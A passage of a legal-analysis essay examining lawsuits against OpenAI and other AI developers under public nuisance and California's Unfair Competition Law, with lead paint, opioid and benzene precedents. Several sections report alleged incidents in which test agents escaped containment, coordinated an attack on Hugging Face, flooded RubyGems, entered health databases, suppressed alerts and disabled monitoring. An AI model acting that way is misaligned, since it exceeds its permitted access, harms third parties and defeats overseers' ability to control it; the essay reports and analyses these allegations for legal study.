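Platformer, quoting Reuters, reports that the eight states have asked courts for a much broader order, one that would forbid work on self-improving models at OpenAI until the company can make sure that such models are "aligned with human values". Such an order would have the same weakness as the one in *LabMD*, because the parties would call rival experts to argue about what alignment means and whether OpenAI had ensured it. State courts do not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, but their orders must also be clear enough to enforce.

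The request is also a poor match for a deception claim. If OpenAI lied about safety, the natural remedy is to make it stop lying, warn its users and pay a penalty. A judge would need a further reason to restrict research on a product that nobody has advertised yet.

### The candid developer

Deception law penalizes companies whose products don't match what they say about them. An AI company can comply by making its model safer or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper.

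Suppose two developers release equally capable models that can help a novice make a known pathogen. One advertises its model as thoroughly tested and safe, although it skipped the tests. The other also skipped the tests, but prominently warns that its model may help people make weapons and that its safeguards are untested. Only the first developer has deceived anyone, but the models are equally dangerous. The warning doesn't protect most of the potential victims, who may never use the model.

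Altman has sometimes been fairly candid about the risks. He told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird quoted the remark when she announced Iowa's suit. A jury might find it callous, but it helps OpenAI a little against a claim of deception, because it is closer to a warning than to a promise of safety.

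The states' strategy could also discourage useful disclosures. OpenAI published an account of the sycophancy update, and plaintiffs now quote it, so lawyers may advise other developers to say less. Saying nothing is risky too, because leaving out an important danger can be deceptive. A company that sells to parents and schools will also find it hard to stay silent about safety, but a developer whose customers are mostly programmers could probably avoid making many promises.

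A regulator could still accuse the candid developer of unfairness. The victims of a pathogen could not reasonably avoid it, and *Neovi* shows that the injured people need not be the company's customers. But the regulator would have to prove an attack was likely, and the current FTC would probably see the case as another Rytr. A public nuisance claim does not require a broken promise, which may be why Florida included one and why California's attorney general brought one in a separate suit in November 2026 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

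## California v. OpenAI: unsafe model development as a public nuisance

English officials first brought public nuisance claims against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. The claim now covers any unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and an American state can use it to make whoever is responsible end the interference. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for public nuisance over how it develops and tests its most advanced models.

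California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the state's Civil Code lets authorised public officials abate a public nuisance, which means removing the condition that causes it or making the defendant pay for its removal.

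### Eighty losses of control

Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days, which matches Hugging Face's estimate of how long the agents were inside its systems. The company's logs of some 17,600 actions run from 9 to 13 July, which probably explains why other accounts give four and a half days. OpenAI has said that the agents were looking for answers to the tasks it was testing them on.

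The state also alleges that earlier, in May and June, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of computer code, and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages. Other alleged targets include foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. California says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

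That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would suggest much weaker containment than eighty in ten million. One agent opening a forbidden web page is also much less alarming than 700 attacking a company. California blames OpenAI for the missing details, accusing it of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

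Much of the case concerns what OpenAI had told the public. California says the company promised close monitoring and test environments strong enough to hold its models. The state alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from models during testing and, in the weeks before the July attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If California can prove all this, it will have evidence of deception for its UCL claim and evidence for its nuisance claim that OpenAI knew about the danger.

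*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to change how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from its risky practices. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The maximum would be only $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, and $88 million even if each of the 17,600 actions counted. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants damages too, but the complaint's title doesn't mention any.

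OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September, included six accounts of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and a voluntary plan for future disclosures. The court has not yet ruled on any of California's allegations.

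### Incidents as evidence of a condition

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over its own losses, and the court would then have to judge the July attack itself. California instead treats the attack and the other escapes as evidence of a dangerous condition, OpenAI's inadequately contained testing, and asks the court to end that condition. A city might similarly use past crashes to show that a road junction needs rebuilding.

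The state therefore does not have to prove what Hugging Face lost, or that each of the 80 losses of control injured somebody. It calls the incidents signs of a "continuing threat" to any computer connected to the internet. Because nobody can name the next victim, the claim is close to one about a latent risk.

Few private plaintiffs could make this argument. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has specially injured them. Hugging Face might qualify, but someone who merely worries that a rogue agent will reach her hospital would not. The attorney general can sue without showing a special injury.

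### What California must prove

The Civil Code's definition of a nuisance dates from 1872. It covers anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

California's highest court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. In that case, the court upheld an order that stopped members of a street gang from appearing together in public in a four-block neighbourhood of San Jose that the gang had taken over. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, judges weigh how serious the harm is against the social value of the defendant's conduct. The state must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial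 factor in creating the nuisance.

OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company is a private matter. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, says that polluting a stream is not a public nuisance if it only deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of clean water for their land, but becomes one if it closes a public beach. On that reasoning, the RubyGems episode may be more useful to California than the far better-known attack on Hugging Face, because a public resource was closed to newcomers for days. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the episode.

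The parties will probably also disagree about which benefits to weigh. OpenAI would point to the medical, scientific and security benefits of advanced AI, some of which California acknowledges. But the state is objecting to tests without adequate containment, and their main benefit is saving time and money. OpenAI could reply that researchers sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, since they learn little about its ability when it refuses a task. That is a good reason to test models without safeguards, but removing them makes a secure test environment more important.

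Pusateri's point about other labs is a weak defence, because a factory cannot excuse its pollution by pointing to the other factories on the river. The point might help OpenAI if the company could show that it contained its models as well as anyone knew how.

### Lead paint

The best precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued paint companies over houses with interior lead paint, which poisons children who swallow chips or dust. The companies, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted the paint for indoor use decades earlier. By the trial, nobody could tell which company's paint was on most of the walls.

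A state appeals court held three companies liable anyway. The cities and counties had to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing of the danger, and that its promotion was a substantial factor in creating the hazard. They did not have to identify who made the paint in any particular house or show which children it had poisoned. The court treated the scattered houses as one public problem because the community shares an interest in homes that do not poison children.

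The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting houses and removing the hazard, with any money left after four years going back to them. The companies argued that this was really an award of damages. The appeals court disagreed, because the fund would prevent future poisoning and would not compensate anyone for past injuries. But it limited the fund to houses built before 1951, because evidence of later promotion was lacking. The trial judge then cut the sum to $409 million, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

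Most claims over statistical harm fail because the plaintiff cannot show which people were harmed. Under *ConAgra*, a state can instead prove its case with evidence about a whole population, so it might try the same theory against a model's harmful disposition. If a chatbot's flattery caused 2,000 extra psychiatric cases a year, as in the earlier example, the state would not have to identify which patients they were.

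Deciding what the money should pay for would be harder. Lead paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it, but a developer can withdraw a flattering model. A fund might instead screen the heaviest users for illness, which would cost about $1 billion in that example. OpenAI would answer that screening treats the consequences of a nuisance after the nuisance has gone.

California's present claim raises a similar question. The state complains that businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A fund to repair systems that agents had broken into and might still be able to enter would resemble the one in *ConAgra*. Paying for better security at every hospital in the state would be much harder to justify, because most of their security weaknesses have nothing to do with OpenAI.

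### Opioids in Oklahoma

Other courts have been less willing to expand public nuisance. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a lead paint claim in 2008 because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. The Oklahoma Supreme Court went further in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), reversing a $465 million judgment against the company. The trial judge had found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading promotion of opioid painkillers helped cause an epidemic of addiction, and had ordered it to pay for one year of treatment and prevention programmes.

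The majority held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that products usually harm individuals and rarely violate a right shared by the public. It also said that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it, and that nuisance liability could last indefinitely, leaving a company liable for something it sold generations ago. The majority did not consider the payments abatement, because they would not stop the conduct that the state called a nuisance. It left the opioid problem to the legislature and regulators.

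The worry about endless liability is reasonable. In *ConAgra*, one company was held liable for advertisements that a business it later acquired had run in the 1920s. But the Oklahoma decision would deny the public this remedy against a seller who knowingly creates a widespread danger, just because the danger reaches people through a product.

California courts do not have to follow Oklahoma's, and opioid cases under California law have had mixed results. In 2021 a state judge in Orange County ruled for four drug makers, finding that the local governments had not proved that false marketing led to improper prescriptions. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found Walgreens liable for a public nuisance because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. Walgreens later agreed to pay the city $230 million. The Walgreens case is a closer match for the claim against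 OpenAI because it was about how a business ran its own operations.

### Testing as conduct

The agents in July ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not sold to anyone. The company chose the tests, built the environment for them, and could have switched the models off. Two of the Oklahoma court's objections therefore have little force here, though its objection about public rights remains. OpenAI had not given up control by selling the models, and its liability would not be endless, because it could end the nuisance by changing its practices.

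Florida's nuisance claim is more vulnerable to rejection. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Florida has asked a court to declare the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. A judge who agreed with the Oklahoma court could reject that request for the same reasons.

Bonta has not always kept to the distinction in public. He said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), and he compared AI models to cars and toys. OpenAI may quote those remarks to argue that this is really a product liability case. The comparison with cars can also help the state, because a carmaker that tests a prototype with bad brakes on a public road endangers people before it has sold a single car.

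The focus on testing also lets the state sue over internal models, which product liability may not cover. The drawback for the state is that a win would have little bearing on the models OpenAI releases, which reach far more people.

### Whether the danger continues

To get an injunction, California must show that the danger still exists. In *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had been violent towards a hospital administrator, because there was no evidence that he was likely to do it again. OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the weaknesses the July attack exposed. If a judge agreed, he or she could still impose penalties for past violations, but would have no continuing nuisance to abate.

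California has some good evidence to the contrary, part of it from OpenAI. Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Headwaters Wire notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. Six days is a short time for a major repair, though OpenAI may have done much of the work before the pause.

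The models also keep changing. Unlike a properly repaired bridge, which should stay safe for years, a test environment that can contain this year's models may not contain next year's. This makes it reasonable to treat OpenAI's testing method as the continuing condition, even if the company has fixed every weakness that the agents used in July.

### Orders a judge could enforce

An order to test models safely would be as vague as the one the Eleventh Circuit struck down in *LabMD*. California would do better to ask for specific steps. The judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to use internet-connected computers to test any model above a set level of hacking ability, and require it to report every escape within three days.

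Courts have supervised technical work before. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could stop copper smelters in Tennessee from destroying its forests and crops with their fumes. In 1915 the court limited one smelter to 20 tons of sulphur a day in the growing season and 40 tons a day the rest of the year, and appointed a scientist from Vanderbilt University to inspect the works. Sulphur is easy to weigh, but nobody has an equally good measure of how well a company controls its agents. A rule written for today's test environments could also be out of date within months.

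More recently, the US Supreme Court has been wary of this role. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), it refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that judges lack an agency's scientific and technological resources. California, however, is suing under its own law, and Congress has given no agency a comparable job for frontier AI. Barmann notes that a broad AI bill is still before Congress. If it passed, it might override state claims like California's.

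OpenAI's own assessment programme may partly show how a court could oversee its safety work. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers unimpressed, because the access appeared much more limited than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. A judge could order OpenAI to give inspectors full access and have them report to the court. The judge would then have to settle disputes about access and evidence, which courts do routinely, but could leave most of the technical assessment to the inspectors.

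### A nuisance without an incident

If OpenAI had used the same flawed test environment but no agent had yet escaped, the state would be complaining of an anticipatory nuisance, a condition that threatens to interfere with others but has not yet done so. The Restatement's examples of public nuisance include storing explosives in the middle of a city, and officials do not have to wait for an explosion before acting.

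The Illinois Supreme Court addressed a similar danger in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company ran a landfill for toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine, with permits from the state. Experts testified that the ground was likely to sink and let the chemicals escape. Although this had not happened yet, the court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it found it highly probable that the site would cause serious harm.

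California could have met that standard in July, since it alleges that escapes had already begun in the spring. Without any escapes, it would need experts to show that one was highly probable, which they could try to do by attacking the test environment themselves. If the experts broke out in nine attempts out of ten, and the models were as good at hacking as the experts, a judge might well be persuaded. But the state could hardly get that evidence unless OpenAI gave the experts access or a court ordered it to.

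A small chance of an enormous disaster would not count as highly probable. But in *Wilsonville*, Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a court should require less probability when the possible harm is more severe. The courts in *LabMD* and the standing cases left that question open, and Ryan's answer is the sensible one. Under his approach, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss might justify an order to improve containment, especially if the improvement were cheap. However, his was only one judge's opinion, and it does not bind California courts.

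Public fear alone would not establish a nuisance. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), California's highest court rejected a nuisance claim by homeowners who feared the electric and magnetic fields from nearby power lines. State regulators had found that the evidence did not show the fields to be dangerous, so a reasonable person would not have been seriously afraid. The evidence that AI models can hack into other companies' systems is much stronger.

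Anticipatory nuisance is less promising when the danger depends on someone else's crime. In 2005, a state appeals court ruled against Californian cities and counties that had sued gun makers, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct put guns in criminals' hands. A developer that released a model able to help a novice make a pathogen would rely on the same argument. In California's case, OpenAI started the agents itself, so the danger does not depend on a criminal.

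## The nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier AI: an injunction against future harm

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), four nonprofits used the same law to seek a much broader remedy. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, they ask a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building stronger models, largely because of possible future disasters. They are not seeking compensation.

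Irreplaceable Education Fund brought the suit with Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and the Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online.

### Five practices and two orders

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful. The first is research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build better versions of themselves. The second is research aimed at building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

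The nonprofits can point to actual events to support their claims about hacking and escapes. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Another agent allegedly bypassed a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The press reports the plaintiffs cite for these incidents are about OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX may ask why they are in the case.

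EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders the plaintiffs want. One would bar the developers from developing or deploying any system more capable than those they had when the suit was filed. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

The limit on capability fits the plaintiffs' fears about future harm better than their evidence about the past. It would allow a model that broke into a database in September to stay in service, because its developer already had it in November, but would prohibit a more capable new model even if that model had never broken into anything.

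Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Meta declined to comment and that the other defendant companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so no answer was due before 12 December.

### Executives as witnesses

Much of the evidence about catastrophe comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk of SpaceX on AI's potential for "civilization destruction". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper which found that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and do severe harm. The quotation from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg makes the much milder point that superhuman AI raises safety concerns.

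The quotations are useful evidence that the developers knew of a danger, and a company will find it awkward to dismiss its own chief executive's warnings as alarmist. They also help the plaintiffs show that their fear is reasonable, which the homeowners in *San Diego Gas & Electric* could not do. But some of the quotations are old. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, so it is not evidence about the models the company trains today.

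Dario Amodei's 25% estimate is more recent, but a court considering an injunction needs to know how much the order would lower the risk. If freezing these five developers cut the chance of disaster from 25% to 24%, the benefit would be large. But a freeze might also raise the risk by letting less careful developers take the lead. Nothing Amodei or the others have said helps a judge decide between these possibilities.

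### Unlawful and unfair practices

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits rely on two of the UCL's three grounds for suing, the "unlawful" and "unfair" prongs. California's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, but the nonprofits' case doesn't depend on anyone having lied.

Under the unlawful prong, a plaintiff can sue over a breach of another law, often even if that law itself gives her no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's highest court let a private company sue supermarkets for selling cigarettes to minors, although the ban was part of the criminal code.

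The nonprofits appear to borrow mainly from the law of public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that the developers endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. This claim closely follows the Civil Code's definition of a nuisance. Borrowing from nuisance law could let the nonprofits avoid its special-injury rule for private plaintiffs, though the developers will probably object that this makes the rule pointless.

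No California statute forbids building a superintelligence, so if the nuisance argument fails, the claims about research have little other legal basis. The hacking claims look easier, because breaking into a computer is a crime. But California's main computer crime law punishes people who act knowingly, and the developers would say that no employee knew what the agents were doing.

The unfair prong has no settled definition outside disputes between competitors. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court required a competitor to show a threat to competition, but left open what consumers must show. Lower appeals courts have since used three different tests.

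| Test for unfairness | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty for the nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The harm outweighs the practice's usefulness | Weighing a harm that has not occurred |
| Public policy | The practice offends a policy found in a specific law | No law forbids building stronger models |
| Federal | A substantial injury that consumers could not avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Most of the feared injury lies in the future |

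The balancing test is the most promising for the nonprofits, since a judge could give some weight to a small chance of an enormous loss. The UCL's injunction provision also helps because it lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the plaintiffs need not wait until a developer has finished a forbidden model.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004 almost anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing large numbers of small businesses over trivial breaches and demanding settlements. California's voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair practice. The attorney general and certain other public lawyers do not have to show a loss.

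The state's highest court explained the new rule in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some contained foreign parts or had gone through assembly abroad. The buyers' locks worked, but the court held that people who would not have bought them without the label had lost money, however little. This is close to the overpayment theory in federal cases, except that under the state rule only economic loss counts as injury.

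Advocacy groups rarely buy the product they complain about, so the more important case for the nonprofits is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy aimed at doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The court held that this diversion of staff time could be a loss of money or property. An organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Resources spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it do not count.

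The loss can be very small compared with the remedy. At $50 an hour, 250 hours of staff time cost $12,500. Under the same rule, a group that spent $12,500 answering calls about rogue agents could ask a judge to halt the work of companies worth trillions of dollars.

### Whether the four groups qualify

Swenson reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advancing AI. That is the right allegation under *Aetna*, but the groups are in different positions.

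The Alliance for Secure AI's mission is closest to the subject of the suit, which could be a disadvantage. A group that exists to warn people about AI would have spent its budget on warnings anyway, so it needs to show what extra costs the developers' practices imposed on it. Public Citizen also works on medicines, energy and trade, so it can more easily show that it had to move staff from other work to AI. Public Citizen cannot rely on injuries to its members, because the California Supreme Court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an association suing under the UCL must have lost something itself. The Heat Initiative could tie its costs to chatbots that talk to children, but would have more trouble tying them to recursive self-improvement. EconoTimes singles out Irreplaceable Education Fund as having shifted resources from other work to AI risks.

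Only one of the four nonprofits has to qualify for the suit to go ahead. A judge will assume at the start of the case that their account is true, so I expect at least one to qualify if it describes its spending in enough detail.

The words "as a result of" may cause the nonprofits more trouble later. If a group spent money responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Meta did not cause that expense. A group that spent money responding to past hacking also has not obviously lost anything because of research into superintelligence. The nonprofits could reply that *Aetna* covers practices that threaten a mission, and that threats by nature concern the future.

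*Aetna* itself may not last. A year after it, the US Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in the mifepristone case. That decision does not bind state courts, but Proposition 64 opens by stating that voters wanted to stop private suits in which no client had an injury under the standing requirements of the US Constitution. The developers can argue that California tied its rule to the federal one, which has since become stricter. The nonprofits can answer that voters had in mind the law of 2004, when several federal courts accepted diverted resources as an injury. For now the nonprofits have the better argument, because California's trial judges have to follow *Aetna* until the state's highest court changes it.

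A paying subscriber would be a safer plaintiff. Someone who would not have bought ChatGPT without OpenAI's safety claims is in the same position as the buyers of Kwikset's locks. Under *McGill* she could seek an order protecting the general public without forming a class. But because her loss would come from misleading advertising, a judge would have good reason to order the advertising corrected and very little reason to freeze the research.

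### A particle collider and a potato field

People have sued to prevent the end of the world before. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole or some other exotic object that would destroy the planet. The European laboratory CERN built the collider, but the US Department of Energy helped pay for it, and the two men argued that the department should have carried out an environmental review.

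The trial judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost, too little to make it a major federal project. In 2010, when the collider had already been colliding particles for months, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that Wagner had no standing because his fear was speculative and the US government did not control the collider. The judges added that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth", could hardly result from a missing review.

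The nonprofits have a much better case than Wagner did. They are suing the companies that build the dangerous systems. CERN's physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural experiment for superintelligence. Several of the developers also say their systems might not be safe, whereas CERN said its machine was. Wagner's failure still shows that judges have little patience for a predicted chain of events when nobody has observed even the first step. The nonprofits' evidence of escaped agents therefore matters to the whole suit, including the parts about research.

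In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), by contrast, a court did block an experiment temporarily. University of California scientists wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had removed a gene, hoping to protect the crop from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw work on altered genes at the time, approved the trial in 1983. A foundation run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, found that the NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, and it kept the trial on hold until the agency had done a proper review.

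Rifkin's foundation only had to show that a government agency had skipped a step required by law, not that the bacteria were likely to hurt anyone. The nonprofits can't make the same argument, because the federal environmental review law applies to decisions by federal agencies, and no agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains it.

The scientists finally sprayed their potatoes in 1987, and the feared disaster did not happen. A review can be worth doing even when it finds no danger, so this outcome does not prove that such suits delay useful work for nothing, as a supporter of the AI companies might argue. It does show that the delay can be costly, and a freeze on frontier AI would cost far more than a late potato trial.

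### The likely objections

Some lawyers doubted that anyone could stop an AI catastrophe in advance before the nonprofits sued, as the full headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates. The developers' most obvious objection is that the harm is speculative. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence that agents get around safety controls credible, but he considers the existential claims speculative. He also says the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. He argues that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and society still allows them because people can test and monitor the risks.

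The comparison helps the nonprofits more than he suggests, because aircraft and new medicines need government approval before they go on sale in the United States and frontier models do not. If the developers want courts to treat their models like aircraft, the plaintiffs can point to this difference.

If the plaintiffs seek a temporary order before trial, a judge will weigh their chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The California Supreme Court said in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This helps people who fear an unlikely catastrophe only a little, because the first factor is the chance of winning the lawsuit, not the chance of the disaster, and the developers would have enormous harms of their own to cite.

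Another objection is that a judge should not make national policy on AI. Under a California doctrine, a court can decline to hear a UCL claim that would draw it into complex policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court let a judge turn away a suit about understaffed nursing homes, partly because a state department already enforced the staffing rules and knew more about them. No department has a comparable job for frontier AI. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September calls for outside safety checks but contains no sanctions, according to EconoTimes. So if a judge declined to hear a case about frontier AI, there would often be no other body to handle it, at least until Congress acts.

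The developers have a stronger version of the argument. *Cel-Tech* also held that courts may not use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, regulates the development of frontier models but does not ban it. The developers will say that the legislature has considered the danger and chosen a milder response. But *Cel-Tech* requires a law that actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct, and rules on how to do something dangerous do not quite amount to permission to do it whatever the risk. I think a court could go either way on this argument under the unfair prong. The argument is less helpful to a developer whose agents have broken into other people's computers, because no legislature has permitted that.

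### How wide the order would be

Even if the plaintiffs won on everything else, the capability limit would probably be too broad, since it would cover a model that was better only at translating poetry. It also needs a way to measure capability, because one model may be better than another at programming and worse at biology. The ban on autonomous research is similarly unclear. Engineers already hand much of their coding to AI agents, and the order does not specify how much human direction would stop the work from being autonomous.

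An injunction also might not reach work done outside California. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), California's highest court presumed that the UCL does not cover conduct in other states. A judge in San Francisco could probably restrict research that a company directs from California, but the company might move the work elsewhere, and developers outside the suit could continue theirs.

The appeals court in *Heckler* faced a smaller version of this problem. The lower court had blocked the potato trial and forbidden the NIH to approve any other release of genetically altered organisms. The appeals court kept the hold on the potato trial but struck out the broader ban. A California judge sympathetic to the nonprofits might likewise refuse the freeze but order a developer to stop a particular practice that had already led to escapes.

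Bot Mutiny reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Unlike a freeze, such an order would let a developer continue once an independent party had checked its work. The judge would still have to choose the overseer and decide what to do if the overseer objected, but would not have to define capability or rule on the future of the technology.

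### Approved bodies in Europe

The European Union has largely removed the question of standing for certain organisations. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which has applied since June 2023, each member state designates qualified entities, usually consumer associations, that can sue on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an entity must be a nonprofit, have done at least a year of public work for consumers, and be independent of businesses with a stake in the case.

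A qualified entity that seeks an injunction must show that the company breached one of the EU laws on a list that includes the AI Act, and that the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. It does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. A member state can require the entity to ask the company to stop first, but if the company has not stopped within two weeks, the entity can go to court.

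German consumer associations have long had a power of this kind. In May 2025 the association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It lost because the judges found, after a preliminary review, that the training was lawful. The association did not have to count staff hours or find a user who had lost money, and the court went straight to whether Meta had broken the law.

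The four American nonprofits could sue more easily in a European court if a member state had approved them, but they could not get their freeze there. A qualified entity can enforce only the rules on the list, and the AI Act does not forbid companies to build more capable models. The entity could ask a judge to make a developer carry out a safety duty that the Act imposes. A group concerned about extinction might also have to explain why extinction is a harm to people as consumers, since most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have bought anything from the developer.

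## Benzene and vehicle recalls: what a regulator must show before anyone is hurt

The order the four nonprofits want from a judge looks more like something a government agency would issue. An agency can write a safety rule without standing or an injured plaintiff, as long as Congress has given it the power. But companies can challenge the rule in court, and the agency will lose if the statute does not cover the problem or the evidence is too weak. The amount of evidence it needs varies widely. American regulators have found it much harder to lower a limit on a known carcinogen than to get a company to recall its whole fleet of driverless cars.

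### From ten parts per million to one

Manufacturers use benzene in fuels, solvents and detergents, and high exposure to it causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the legal limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The oil industry sued. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court threw out the new limit by 5 votes to 4.

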